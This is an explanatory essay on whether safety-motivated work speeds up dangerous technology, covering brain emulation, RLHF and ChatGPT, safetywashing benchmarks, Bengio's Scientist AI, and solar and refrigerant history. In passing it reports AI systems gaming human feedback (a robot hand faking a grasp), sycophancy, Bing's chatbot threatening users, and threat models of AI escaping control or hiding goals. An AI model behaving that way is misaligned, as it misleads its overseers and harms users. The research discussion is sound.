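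An emulation might also inherit human motives, but only if the copy were very faithful. People can be selfish and cruel, and even an exceptionally virtuous person might behave differently as very fast software with a chance to take over the world.

The third supposed advantage was a slower rise from human to far superhuman ability, which would give people more time to react. Bostrom saw no clear reason to expect this, though emulations would probably use computers less efficiently than AI and so might have less spare computing power to expand into. A slower rise would also make it more likely that many competing groups would share power, and he doubted that this would be good.

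Emulation also wouldn't remove the need to face AI. Mature AI would be more powerful than emulations, so somebody would probably still build it. The world would then go through two dangerous transitions, whereas it might go through only one if AI came first.

The first transition might make the second safer, because emulations could narrow the gap in ability between AI and the minds trying to control it. Bostrom imagined a project with a six-month lead whose emulations ran 100,000 times faster than a human brain. They would have the equivalent of 50,000 years to work on the control problem of ensuring that a highly capable AI does what people want. Eth gives this more weight than Bostrom does, and thinks copies of clever and ethical people would be the best available builders of AI. But Eth also discusses Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which employers copy whichever minds earn the most.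 Hanson expects those minds to be careful and hard-working, though their economy would be so competitive that firms might treat safeguards as a luxury.

Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and the arrival of emulation carries 10 per cent. Developing emulation first then lowers the total risk only if it cuts the later risk from AI to below about 22 per cent, which might be achievable. Now suppose that half the time the push for emulation produces neuromorphic AI instead, with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. The push would then be no riskier than going straight to AI only if the total risk when it succeeds were at most 10 per cent. The arrival of emulation already carries that much risk, so the later transition to AI would have to be perfectly safe.

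Bostrom did see one advantage in emulation's slowness. It needs so much visible preparation that he was confident, in 2014, that it was at least fifteen or twenty years away, whereas someone might build AI after an unexpected idea. Hurrying emulation would therefore matter mainly if machine intelligence of every kind came fairly late. He concluded that promoting it is most attractive to someone who:

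- is very pessimistic about people solving the control problem for AI;
- is not too worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition, or power shared among many groups;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervenes;
- wants superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late.

Few people are likely to hold all four views at once, because someone pessimistic enough to want emulation has reason to fear neuromorphic AI even more.

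### The experts' guesses

The Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, held a two-day workshop for experts after its 2011 summit and published a short report. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong thread, quotes and discusses the report. The experts expected neuromorphic AI to come before emulation, and they put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if AI built from scratch came first.

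That is about as pessimistic as Bostrom's first condition requires, yet the group's best guess was that humanity "should not accelerate WBE-related tech" (whole brain emulation). The deciding consideration was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. In its report, the group called this a tiebreaker, which suggests that the other considerations were nearly balanced. It also acknowledged many shortcomings in how it had collected the estimates.

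One reader didn't see why neuromorphic AI should come before whole brain emulation, since knowing how to simulate single neurons doesn't tell you how to arrange them into a mind, just as having transistors doesn't tell you how to write an intelligent program. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence and left a working example of how to connect them. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so engineers will probably be able to simulate those parts before the whole. This reply seems stronger, but it only gives reason to expect useful fragments early, not to think a fragment would be enough for dangerous AI.

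*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates when emulation might arrive. Emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can afford it, a scanner that can capture a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg gave each of these a range of plausible values, such as a million to a billion dollars for the computing budget, and had a computer draw from the ranges 100,000 times. If emulation ever arrives, the model puts the chance of it arriving before 2064 at 50 per cent, and before 2040 at 2.4 per cent.

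These dates depend heavily on the model's inputs. When Sandberg used older data on the cost of computing, the chance of emulation before 2040 rose to 10 per cent, and the share of runs in which computers never became powerful enough rose from 20 to 51 per cent. He said the model mostly combined his own guesses.

The order in which the requirements arrive may be more useful than the dates. Computing power came last in 56 per cent of Sandberg's runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. If computing comes last, the scans and the neuroscience are finished before computers are fast enough for emulation. Neuromorphic AI would probably need less computing, since it can leave out most of the biological detail, so its developers could use the finished work first. If neuroscience comes last, the computers are ready and a partial understanding of the brain might be enough to build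 neuromorphic AI. Sandberg didn't model neuromorphic AI, but in both cases his results leave ample opportunity for it to arrive before emulation.

### Tools that help a copy more than an imitation

Eth accepted that brain research could lead to neuromorphic AI, but thought a funder could choose which parts of that research to support. All three routes to machine intelligence need powerful computers. AI from scratch also needs AI research, and both brain-based routes need neuroscience. Eth argued that only emulation is likely to need nanoscale neural probes, which would record what happens inside and between the cells of a living brain.

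Besides passing on electrical pulses, neurons process information in their branches and signal with about ten common chemicals and some 200 less common ones. Slices of a dead brain show its structure but not this activity. Emulation needs these details, whereas brain-inspired AI can use the general principles and fill the gaps with ordinary programming. Bostrom and Sandberg argued in 2008 that scans of dead brains, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, might be enough for emulation. If they were right, emulation could do without probes of living brains, and funding those probes would give emulation less of an advantage.

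Probes would also help neuroscience in general, which would bring neuromorphic AI closer. Eth answered that the two brain-based technologies would probably arrive close together, with AI from scratch much earlier or much later. Suppose neuromorphic AI would arrive in forty years and emulation in forty-two, and the probes shorten these to thirty-five and thirty-two. If AI from scratch is due in fifty years, emulation now comes first instead of neuromorphic AI. If AI from scratch is due in thirty years, it comes first with or without the probes, so the probes do no harm.

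But the probes have to speed up emulation enough for it to arrive before neuromorphic AI. If they brought neuromorphic AI forward to thirty-five years and emulation only to thirty-six, neuromorphic AI would still arrive first, and it would now also arrive before an AI from scratch due in thirty-eight. So a tool that speeds up the chosen technology only slightly more than its rival can be worse than no tool.

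### What happened to the race

AI developers made most of their progress without waiting for either kind of brain research, by training large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. The first artificial neurons, in the 1940s, were simplified versions of real ones. But that borrowing from biology came decades before anyone proposed speeding up emulation as a safety measure, so it can't be a side effect of the hedge.

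Much of what Bostrom feared from neuromorphic AI happened anyway, though developers took a different route from the one that people debating emulation had studied carefully. He disliked neuromorphic AI because people could build it without understanding it, and developers still can't explain in detail how their large networks reach their answers. In his article for The Conversation, he had worried about brute force for the same reason, because massive computing power can partly replace insight.

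Emulation has advanced too, but from a much earlier starting point. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards it. They distinguish an emulation, which behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, from a simulation, which only produces similar behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up.

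Researchers have complete wiring maps of the brains of a small worm and of fruit flies. In mice, the largest piece they have mapped in similar detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and human checkers have corrected only a small fraction of its neurons. In a human sample of about the same size, they have fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording brain activity is harder still. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The nearest attempt, in young zebrafish, covered about 80 per cent of the brain but was too slow to catch individual pulses.

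Zanichelli and colleagues expect structural mapping to stay ahead of activity recording, which Eth had warned would favour imitation over emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues also think that today's models are limited more fundamentally by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power, although computing power was the most common bottleneck in Sandberg's model. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes a dataset that may help. It combines the activity and structure of a single zebrafish's brain, a pairing that is very rare.

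In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body, which then performed several behaviours. The model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* explains that the model was built from a wiring map, with machine learning used to predict which signalling chemical each neuron releases. The model probably does not meet the stricter definition of an emulation, because these data leave out much of what determines how real neurons respond. A human brain also has nearly 700,000 times as many neurons as the model.

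### Which field helped the other?

So far AI has clearly helped brain mapping, but there is little sign that brain mapping has helped AI. Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues credit the drop to faster microscopes and AI that traces the neurons. AI, the technology people feared, has therefore sped up the one that some of them hoped would arrive first. This doesn't count towards *k*, because the help went the other way.

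People hope that brain research will improve AI. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* describes a workshop on exchange between the two fields that drew nearly 2,000 people. The Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* presents brain technology as a possible answer to the threat from AGI and, in the same sentence, as a source of ideas for building "more human-like AGI". But these are plans, and no leading AI system's abilities clearly come from a map of a brain.

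This suggests that *k* has been low, but it is weak evidence about what a large effort would have done, because nobody made one. A few hundred people may not produce enough new knowledge to noticeably affect a field as big as AI. A crash programme with tens of thousands of neuroscientists might have had the effect Bostrom feared.

Some people still support the hedge. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) asked whether emulation could be sped up enough to arrive before unaligned AGI, now that many people expected AGI sooner. A nearer danger makes protection more urgent, but it also makes slow protection less likely to be ready in time. At $100 a neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a zebrafish's. Costs may keep falling quickly, especially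 with help from AI. But Bostrom's third condition, that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, no longer looks plausible.

### Judging a project by its unfinished stages

Emulation's supporters mostly compared finished products, as lump1 did with the robots. A copied human mind may well be safer than an artificial one, but a fifty-year programme would have only unfinished work for almost all of that time. It might also run out of money in year thirty and never produce anything more.

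A funder can go through a long project stage by stage and ask what other people could do with the results if the work stopped there. It can count the other uses of each stage even if it can't identify the danger. In a project to build a settlement, for example, a robot that can repair almost any machine would be useful in nearly every industry, while a record of how fifty people got on during two years in a sealed building would be useful to hardly anyone except the builders of another settlement.

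The foundation could pay for the specialized work first and leave the repair robot until the last few years, so that others would have little time to exploit it before the settlement was ready. Delaying the robot would lengthen the programme if the early trials needed it. The plan would also fail if the unknown danger depended on something with only one outside use, which would rank among the safest things to build if judged by its number of uses.

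## AI safety research that also made AI more capable

Research on AI safety produced *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), one of the methods behind ChatGPT. RLHF trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Several of the people who developed it wanted to make AI safer, and it also made AI much easier to sell. In this case, the chosen path is research on keeping AI under human control, and the dangerous path is the development of AI too powerful to control. Everyone in the debate knows which danger they mean, and some of them have worked on both paths, but they still disagree about how much progress on one speeds up the other.

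### From backflips to ChatGPT

A programmer can easily write a rule that rewards a program for winning at chess, but not one that rewards it for being helpful. A slightly wrong rule can teach an AI to do something nobody wanted. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a method for learning the rule from human choices. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A program learned to predict the person's choices, and the robot practised whatever that program scored highly. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

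The method had a weakness that still worries safety researchers. In another test, a robot hand learned to hover between an object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano explained that he saw human feedback as a first step toward methods in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. Most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so his group first had to show that the basic version worked.

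OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might answer a question with more questions. OpenAI hired people to write good answers for it to imitate, and then to rank several of its own answers to the same request. It then trained a second model to predict the rankings, and trained the first to give answers that the second scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training mainly made GPT-3's existing knowledge usable, and even for the largest version it took less than 2 per cent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

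On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which combined a newer model, more human feedback and a free chat page. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January and could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster.

### Money and rivals

Microsoft and OpenAI had been discussing a larger investment before ChatGPT appeared, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced it would put in billions of dollars. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft announced one for its Bing search engine the next day. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

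Even if OpenAI had hidden every detail of its training, investors would still have put in money, because anyone could see how popular the product was. The new investors had little reason to spend that money on safety. They wanted better products, which meant more chips, more engineers and larger models. The foundation's settlement could attract money in the same way. If fifty people lived comfortably for a year on recycled air, investors would notice the company that supplied the microbes, and the foundation would have no say in what that company did next.

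Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worried about the new competitors as well as the money. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading laboratories at the time, and that governments would find AI harder to regulate once both companies were committed to it. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome regulation because they can more easily afford to comply than small ones.

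ChatGPT's success also caused alarm, which may have helped safety. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, but the companies did not pause.

### Christiano's defence and the critics' answer

Christiano defended training AI on human feedback about two months after ChatGPT came out. He accepted that the method makes AI more useful, but thought it had sped up progress only slightly and had helped safety research a good deal. Researchers can observe how a model trained on human judgments learns to fool its judges only after somebody trains one. Several more ambitious proposals for controlling AI use the same techniques.

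He also thought companies would soon have done it anyway. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and once chatbots mattered commercially, somebody would have tried reinforcement learning too. He made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten, and had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

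Christiano added that delay might do harm. If models had stayed awkward to use, he argued, people would have underestimated them for longer, and investment would have risen more abruptly once people realized how capable the models were. This is possible, but the same argument would justify almost any work that shows people what AI can do.

Habryka answered that human feedback was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as another $10 billion of investment, and he raised his estimate of its impact by half when he saw the UBS figures. Christiano thought the free chat page and the better underlying model mattered more. He thought investors were about to discover what language models could do, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

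Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka was assuming total AI spending of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so his $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending.

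Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. OpenAI had trained one model in 2022 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and a later one by reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later model was only modestly better, and OpenAI may have changed other things as well. Habryka pointed to Bing's chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its first users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Habryka concluded that a company could not sell a chatbot without the method. Someone else in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since even older models without the method repeated themselves less. Neither comparison changed only the training method, so they don't establish how much human feedback contributed.

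### What would have happened otherwise

The dispute depends mostly on what would have happened without the safety researchers' work, which nobody can observe. If Google would have released an equally good chatbot six months later, the researchers brought the rush of money forward by six months at most. Their effect was much larger if companies would otherwise have ignored training on human feedback for five years.

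One commenter pointed out that this reasoning applies to the benefits too. If others would have developed human feedback anyway, they would also have provided whatever safety it brings, and Christiano's work would have made no difference. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that most science and engineering has its effect by making something happen sooner. That is true, but it also matters if a commercial boom comes sooner.

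The claim that others would have done the research anyway is therefore not enough to defend it. If the claim is true, the research did less harm but also less good, and the coupling strength *k* stays roughly the same. The claim helps Christiano only if others would have supplied the capability gains without the safety gains, which is possible. A company has a strong reason to make its chatbot pleasant, and less reason to study how the chatbot misleads the people who rate it. If others would have done only the commercial part of the work, safety researchers added little to that part and a lot to the safety part.

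Christiano himself gave the best reply to this, which is that the more advanced methods human feedback was supposed to lead to did not work well on the models of the time. They needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers might therefore have lost little by working on something else until companies developed human feedback.

The estimates in weeks put a rough limit on *k*. Suppose AGI was ten years away. Bringing it closer by Habryka's figure of sixteen weeks makes progress about 3 per cent faster, so *k* was below 1 if human feedback made safety research more than 3 per cent faster. With Christiano's highest figure of four weeks, less than 1 per cent would be enough. If the world was also likely to find other solutions, given time, *k* has to be lower. When it has to be below 1/3, safety research must go about 10 per cent faster on Habryka's figure.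 That still seems achievable, but neither Habryka nor Christiano estimated how much human feedback sped up safety research.

Their figures also date from early 2023. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models on much more than human feedback, including mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. If tools and skills developed for human feedback made this happen sooner, the estimate of a few weeks is too low.

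### Safety tests that track capability

More capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers, as the textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* notes, but they may also be better at deceiving people. This makes it hard to tell whether a model that does well on a safety test has become safer or only more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this for many of the tests safety researchers use.

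Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general capability. They combined the models' results on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, weighting the tests so that the combined scores varied as much as possible between models. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test, counting a higher score as safer. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 0.40 as low.

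| What the safety test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long passages | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognizing what is morally relevant | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people like | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Winning users' votes against other models | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
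| Refusing harmful requests disguised by human-written tricks | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked capability. These included tests of whether people like a model's answers, which is what training on human feedback aims to improve. A company can raise its score on such a test by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

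The result sometimes depends on how researchers measure a property. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy because the score also depends partly on accuracy. A measure that leaves accuracy out had a correlation of only 0.20.

The study compares finished models, so it cannot show that safety research speeds up AI. Much of the effect probably runs from capability to safety scores, since more computing improves a model's results on nearly everything, including many tests labeled "safety". A low correlation also doesn't prove that a test is good. The strong negative correlation for weapons follows almost automatically from counting a model's ignorance as safety.

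But the study does help show what would have happened without a funder's support. If a safety property improves whenever models get larger, companies will improve it anyway, and a funder who pays for it gains little. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was worse in the more capable models, so a funder can't expect larger models to fix it. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist as models grow, and to report how closely scores on each new test correlate with capability.

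Ren and colleagues were especially critical of scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do. Christiano had hoped human feedback would lead to this research. Ren and colleagues found that two datasets common in scalable oversight experiments were in effect capability tests, and that people increasingly used the term for work on making models better at mathematics.

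### Spillover in a laboratory's computing budget

Gan (2026) assumes a figure for how much safety research speeds up capability, which Ren and colleagues did not measure, and works out what follows. In the model, a laboratory starts with 50 per cent of its computing on capability research, 5 per cent on safety research and 45 per cent on serving customers. If no regulator intervenes, the laboratory has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a forecasting group's worked example. A regulator can move computing between the three uses, provided that customers don't lose too much service and no stage of progress arrives more than a year late.

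Gan models spillover by counting each unit of computing spent on safety as a fifth of a unit of capability research. If the regulator raises the safety share to 14.5 per cent by taking computing from customers, then by the model's formulas safety knowledge grows about 35 per cent faster and capability about 1.8 per cent faster, so *k* is well below 0.1. The spillover adds about 0.6 percentage points to a roughly 58 per cent chance of catastrophe.

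Not knowing about the spillover does much more harm. If safety work also advances capability, the regulator in this example could move 2.4 percentage points of computing from capability research to safety, and capability would still advance as fast as it did at the start. Gan calculates that a regulator who knew about the spillover could choose a rule that lowers the chance of catastrophe by a further 5.4 points. Across the thirteen versions of the technology Gan considers, ignorance raises that chance by up to 5.9 points when there is spillover and by almost nothing when there isn't. Finding out whether spillover exists would eliminate the 5.9-point loss, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

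The regulator in the model can compensate for spillover because it controls all of the laboratory's computing. Christiano's group could publish a method, but it had no power to cut anyone else's capability research to offset the spillover. The model also fixes the growth of total computing in advance, so a success like ChatGPT's can't attract more computing, which is the main way critics think human feedback did harm.

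The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and laboratories don't yet keep the records needed to measure the true value. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety, using best-effort labels for a single week of 2026.

### What Scientist AI shares with agents

A funder might hope to avoid these problems by supporting a different kind of AI. The leading companies are building agents, AI systems that plan and act to achieve goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would suggest theories that fit the data, favouring simple ones. The other would weigh all the plausible theories together to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would have no goals and no memory between questions. Bengio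 and colleagues argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and some means of acting, so removing any one of these prevents most of the danger.

Building Scientist AI takes much of what building AI agents takes. In the short term, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would adapt an existing language model from a leading AI company. They would train the long-term version from scratch, but it would still need neural networks and a great deal of computing power. In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads this research, announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA (LawZero, 2026).

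LawZero is so small that its use of the same chips probably does little to speed up agents. After a grant from the Gates Foundation, it had raised just over $35 million in total. According to the accounts Gan cites, Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every fourteen hours in the second quarter of 2026.

Shared methods are a bigger concern. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to need far less real-world data than today's language models, because it would learn how the world works and then practise on examples it generated itself. They compare this to the way programs became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against themselves. Those programs had the goal of winning, as an agent might, and if the method works as well as Bengio and colleagues hope, developers of agents will want to use it too.

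Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the finished system would also need little more to become an agent. Somebody could ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, feed in the results and ask again. They propose having a second copy of Scientist AI check questions and answers and block any that seem too likely to cause harm. They also call for tight security, laws and treaties, because they don't think technical measures can be enough. Security may matter most, because anyone who stole the system could run it without the second copy.

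LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that such a system is extremely unlikely to develop hidden goals in training, because its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The argument rests on stated assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the system. LawZero is now researching how to build such agents itself. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, says Bengio believes they would keep the safety guarantees. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that people might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a dangerous one. If the project does produce agents, its safety would depend on extending the argument to cover them.

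Scientist AI could speed up the release of other companies' agents even if nobody copied it. Bengio and colleagues want it to check what agents propose to do, so that companies can deploy them safely. This would be a large benefit if it caught nearly every dangerous action, but a checker that missed more of them might lead companies to release agents they would otherwise have held back. Training language models on human feedback had a similar effect, because it made them polite enough for companies to sell.

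Bengio and colleagues hope for the opposite effect. If people could get many of the benefits of AI without agents, governments might find it easier to agree on limits for agents, and *k* could be negative. That would require Scientist AI to be ready while governments still had time to act. Wiblin reports that critics worry it will come too late to matter, because the leading systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. In that case it would protect nobody, but developers of agents could still use any methods LawZero had published.

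## When the safe technology displaced the harmful one

Bengio and his colleagues hope that Scientist AI will give people less reason to build agents. The best evidence for the foundation's hedge comes from past cases in which a safer technology took business from a harmful one. In such cases the coupling strength *k* is negative. Solar power has begun to displace fossil fuels, and manufacturers have twice replaced dangerous refrigerants with ones that looked safer.

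### How solar panels became cheap

Solar panels cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*. Over those years the total capacity ever installed doubled about 21 times. Many published studies put the average fall in price at roughly 20 per cent with each doubling, though the two prices given here imply about 24 per cent. Economists call this pattern Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, an engineer who noticed it in aircraft manufacturing in 1936.

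Sandberg says people deliberately developed solar power as a substitute for fossil fuels, at first because they worried these would run out and later because of pollution and climate change. He thinks solar power is a better model for speeding up a technology than the atomic bomb project or the Moon landings, which used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

Governments paid for research and also created customers. In 2000, for instance, Germany passed a law that guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. Solar power still cost far more than coal power, but the guarantee made panels worth buying. Manufacturers used the money from these orders to build larger factories, where they wasted less silicon and spoiled fewer cells. As panels got cheaper, people found new uses for them, and the extra orders paid for still larger factories.

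Each fall in price came from many small improvements. In the 1980s manufacturers began slicing silicon with wire saws, which were faster and wasted less of it. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, estimate that this one change cut the cost of a panel from $29 to $24 a watt. MIT's *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* (2018) describes an earlier study of the 97 per cent fall in panel costs from 1980 to 2012. That study attributed about 60 per cent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market and about 30 per cent to publicly funded research.

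It is hard to prove that extra production lowers prices, because lower prices also increase production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested forecasts for 51 products. Forecasts based on total production did only slightly better than forecasts that assumed costs fall at a steady annual rate, because production of most things grows so smoothly that the two methods give nearly the same answer. Better evidence comes from the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because prices had fallen. Our World in Data reports that prices fell faster while wartime production was rising and more slowly after the war.

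A foundation that subsidized a settlement couldn't expect its price to fall as the price of solar panels did. Manufacturers got better at making solar panels because they made billions of nearly identical cells, but the world may build only one settlement. Repeated production could make the settlement's lamps, pumps and sensors cheaper, but those are also the parts that people on the dangerous path are most likely to want.

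Kavlak and colleagues traced 81 innovations that affected the cost of solar power and found that many came from the semiconductor and electronics industries. Solar subsidies worked as well as they did partly because chip makers had already learned how to grow and process very pure silicon.

### Replacing fossil fuels or adding to them

In 2025 the world generated 30 per cent more solar electricity than the year before, and more than ten times as much as in 2015. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that the increase in solar covered three quarters of the growth in electricity demand. Other low-carbon sources more than covered the rest, so generation from fossil fuels fell by 0.2 per cent. This was only the fifth year this century without a rise. *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026) adds that Ember attributes the earlier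 falls to economic crises and other one-off events.

World electricity generation from fossil fuels fell by only 38 terawatt-hours. China and India together generated 108 terawatt-hours less, so the rest of the world generated about 70 more.

Electricity is also only part of the energy people use. Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) shows that fossil fuels still made up 86 per cent of the total supply in 2025, and that carbon dioxide emissions from burning them rose by 1.1 per cent. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that coal, oil and gas all reached record highs. Over ten years, wind and solar power grew fivefold, while coal grew by 6 per cent, oil by 9 and gas by 21. Evans and Nam point out that the 86 per cent figure exaggerates dependence on fossil fuels because it counts all the heat in the fuel,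 about two thirds of which is wasted. Even allowing for this, the world burns more fossil fuel each year, although solar power has helped stop fossil-fuelled electricity generation from rising.

The hedge depends instead on how much more fossil fuel people would have burned without solar power. York, in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012), compared most of the world's countries over fifty years and found that each extra unit of electricity from non-fossil sources had replaced less than a tenth of a unit from fossil fuels. For energy as a whole, the figure was less than a quarter. Sikirica (2024), in *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, extended the record to 2021 and again found only partial replacement. But *What are the real implications for CO2 as generation from renewables increases?* (2024) found that in California, extra solar power cut emissions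 by 91 per cent of the expected amount, and wind power by 95 per cent.

These findings cover different timescales. When the sun comes out in California, grid operators turn down a gas plant within the hour. Over decades, people use more electricity because it becomes cheaper and more plentiful, and the hourly figures miss this effect. York's figures include it, but most come from before solar power was cheap. They may also understate replacement, because a country that expects demand to rise quickly may build every kind of power station at once.

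If solar output hadn't grown in 2025 and fossil fuels had made up the whole shortfall, fossil generation would have risen by about 600 terawatt-hours. At York's rate, it would have risen by less than 30, and people would have used less electricity instead.

Even if all the added solar power replaced fossil generation, *k* would be only mildly negative. A 30 per cent rise in solar output would have lowered fossil generation by about 3 per cent, so *k* would be roughly −0.1, using output as a proxy for speed. In 2015 the same percentage rise would have lowered it by about half a per cent, because there was so little solar power then. Engineers built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for most of the time since, solar power displaced almost nothing.

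Replacing fossil fuels late and only partly still does a lot to limit climate change, because warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people emit. Replacing half the fuel prevents roughly half of the further warming. Late and partial replacement, like an imperfect ban, helps much less against a technology that could end civilization the first time somebody used it.

### Three generations of refrigerants

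Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, as Edelmann explains in *The Life and Legacy of Thomas Midgley Jr*. All three are poisonous, and leaks killed people in their homes. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator company Frigidaire, asked the chemist Thomas Midgley to find something better. Charles Kettering, the company's head of research, recalled in the radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime* that the new gas must not be flammable, poisonous or irritating to people, and should not be expensive.

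Midgley's team considered compounds of fluorine, apparently because of a mistake in a reference book, according to EBSCO. They chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine. To show how safe one of them was, Midgley inhaled it in front of chemists and blew out a candle with it. The chemical company Du Pont introduced the gases as Freon in December 1930, according to Phillips's *Du Pont Introduces Freon*.

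In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs after they leak. CFCs hardly react with anything, which is why they don't burn or poison people. For the same reason, almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, and they eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

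In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. At first it only required them to halve their use of the main CFCs, but they soon strengthened it to require a complete phase-out. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his lecture that the industry might have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and Crutzen thought the world would then have faced catastrophic ozone loss everywhere by the 1970s, probably before anybody knew enough chemistry to explain it. When Midgley's team chose chlorine, nobody knew that the choice mattered for ozone.

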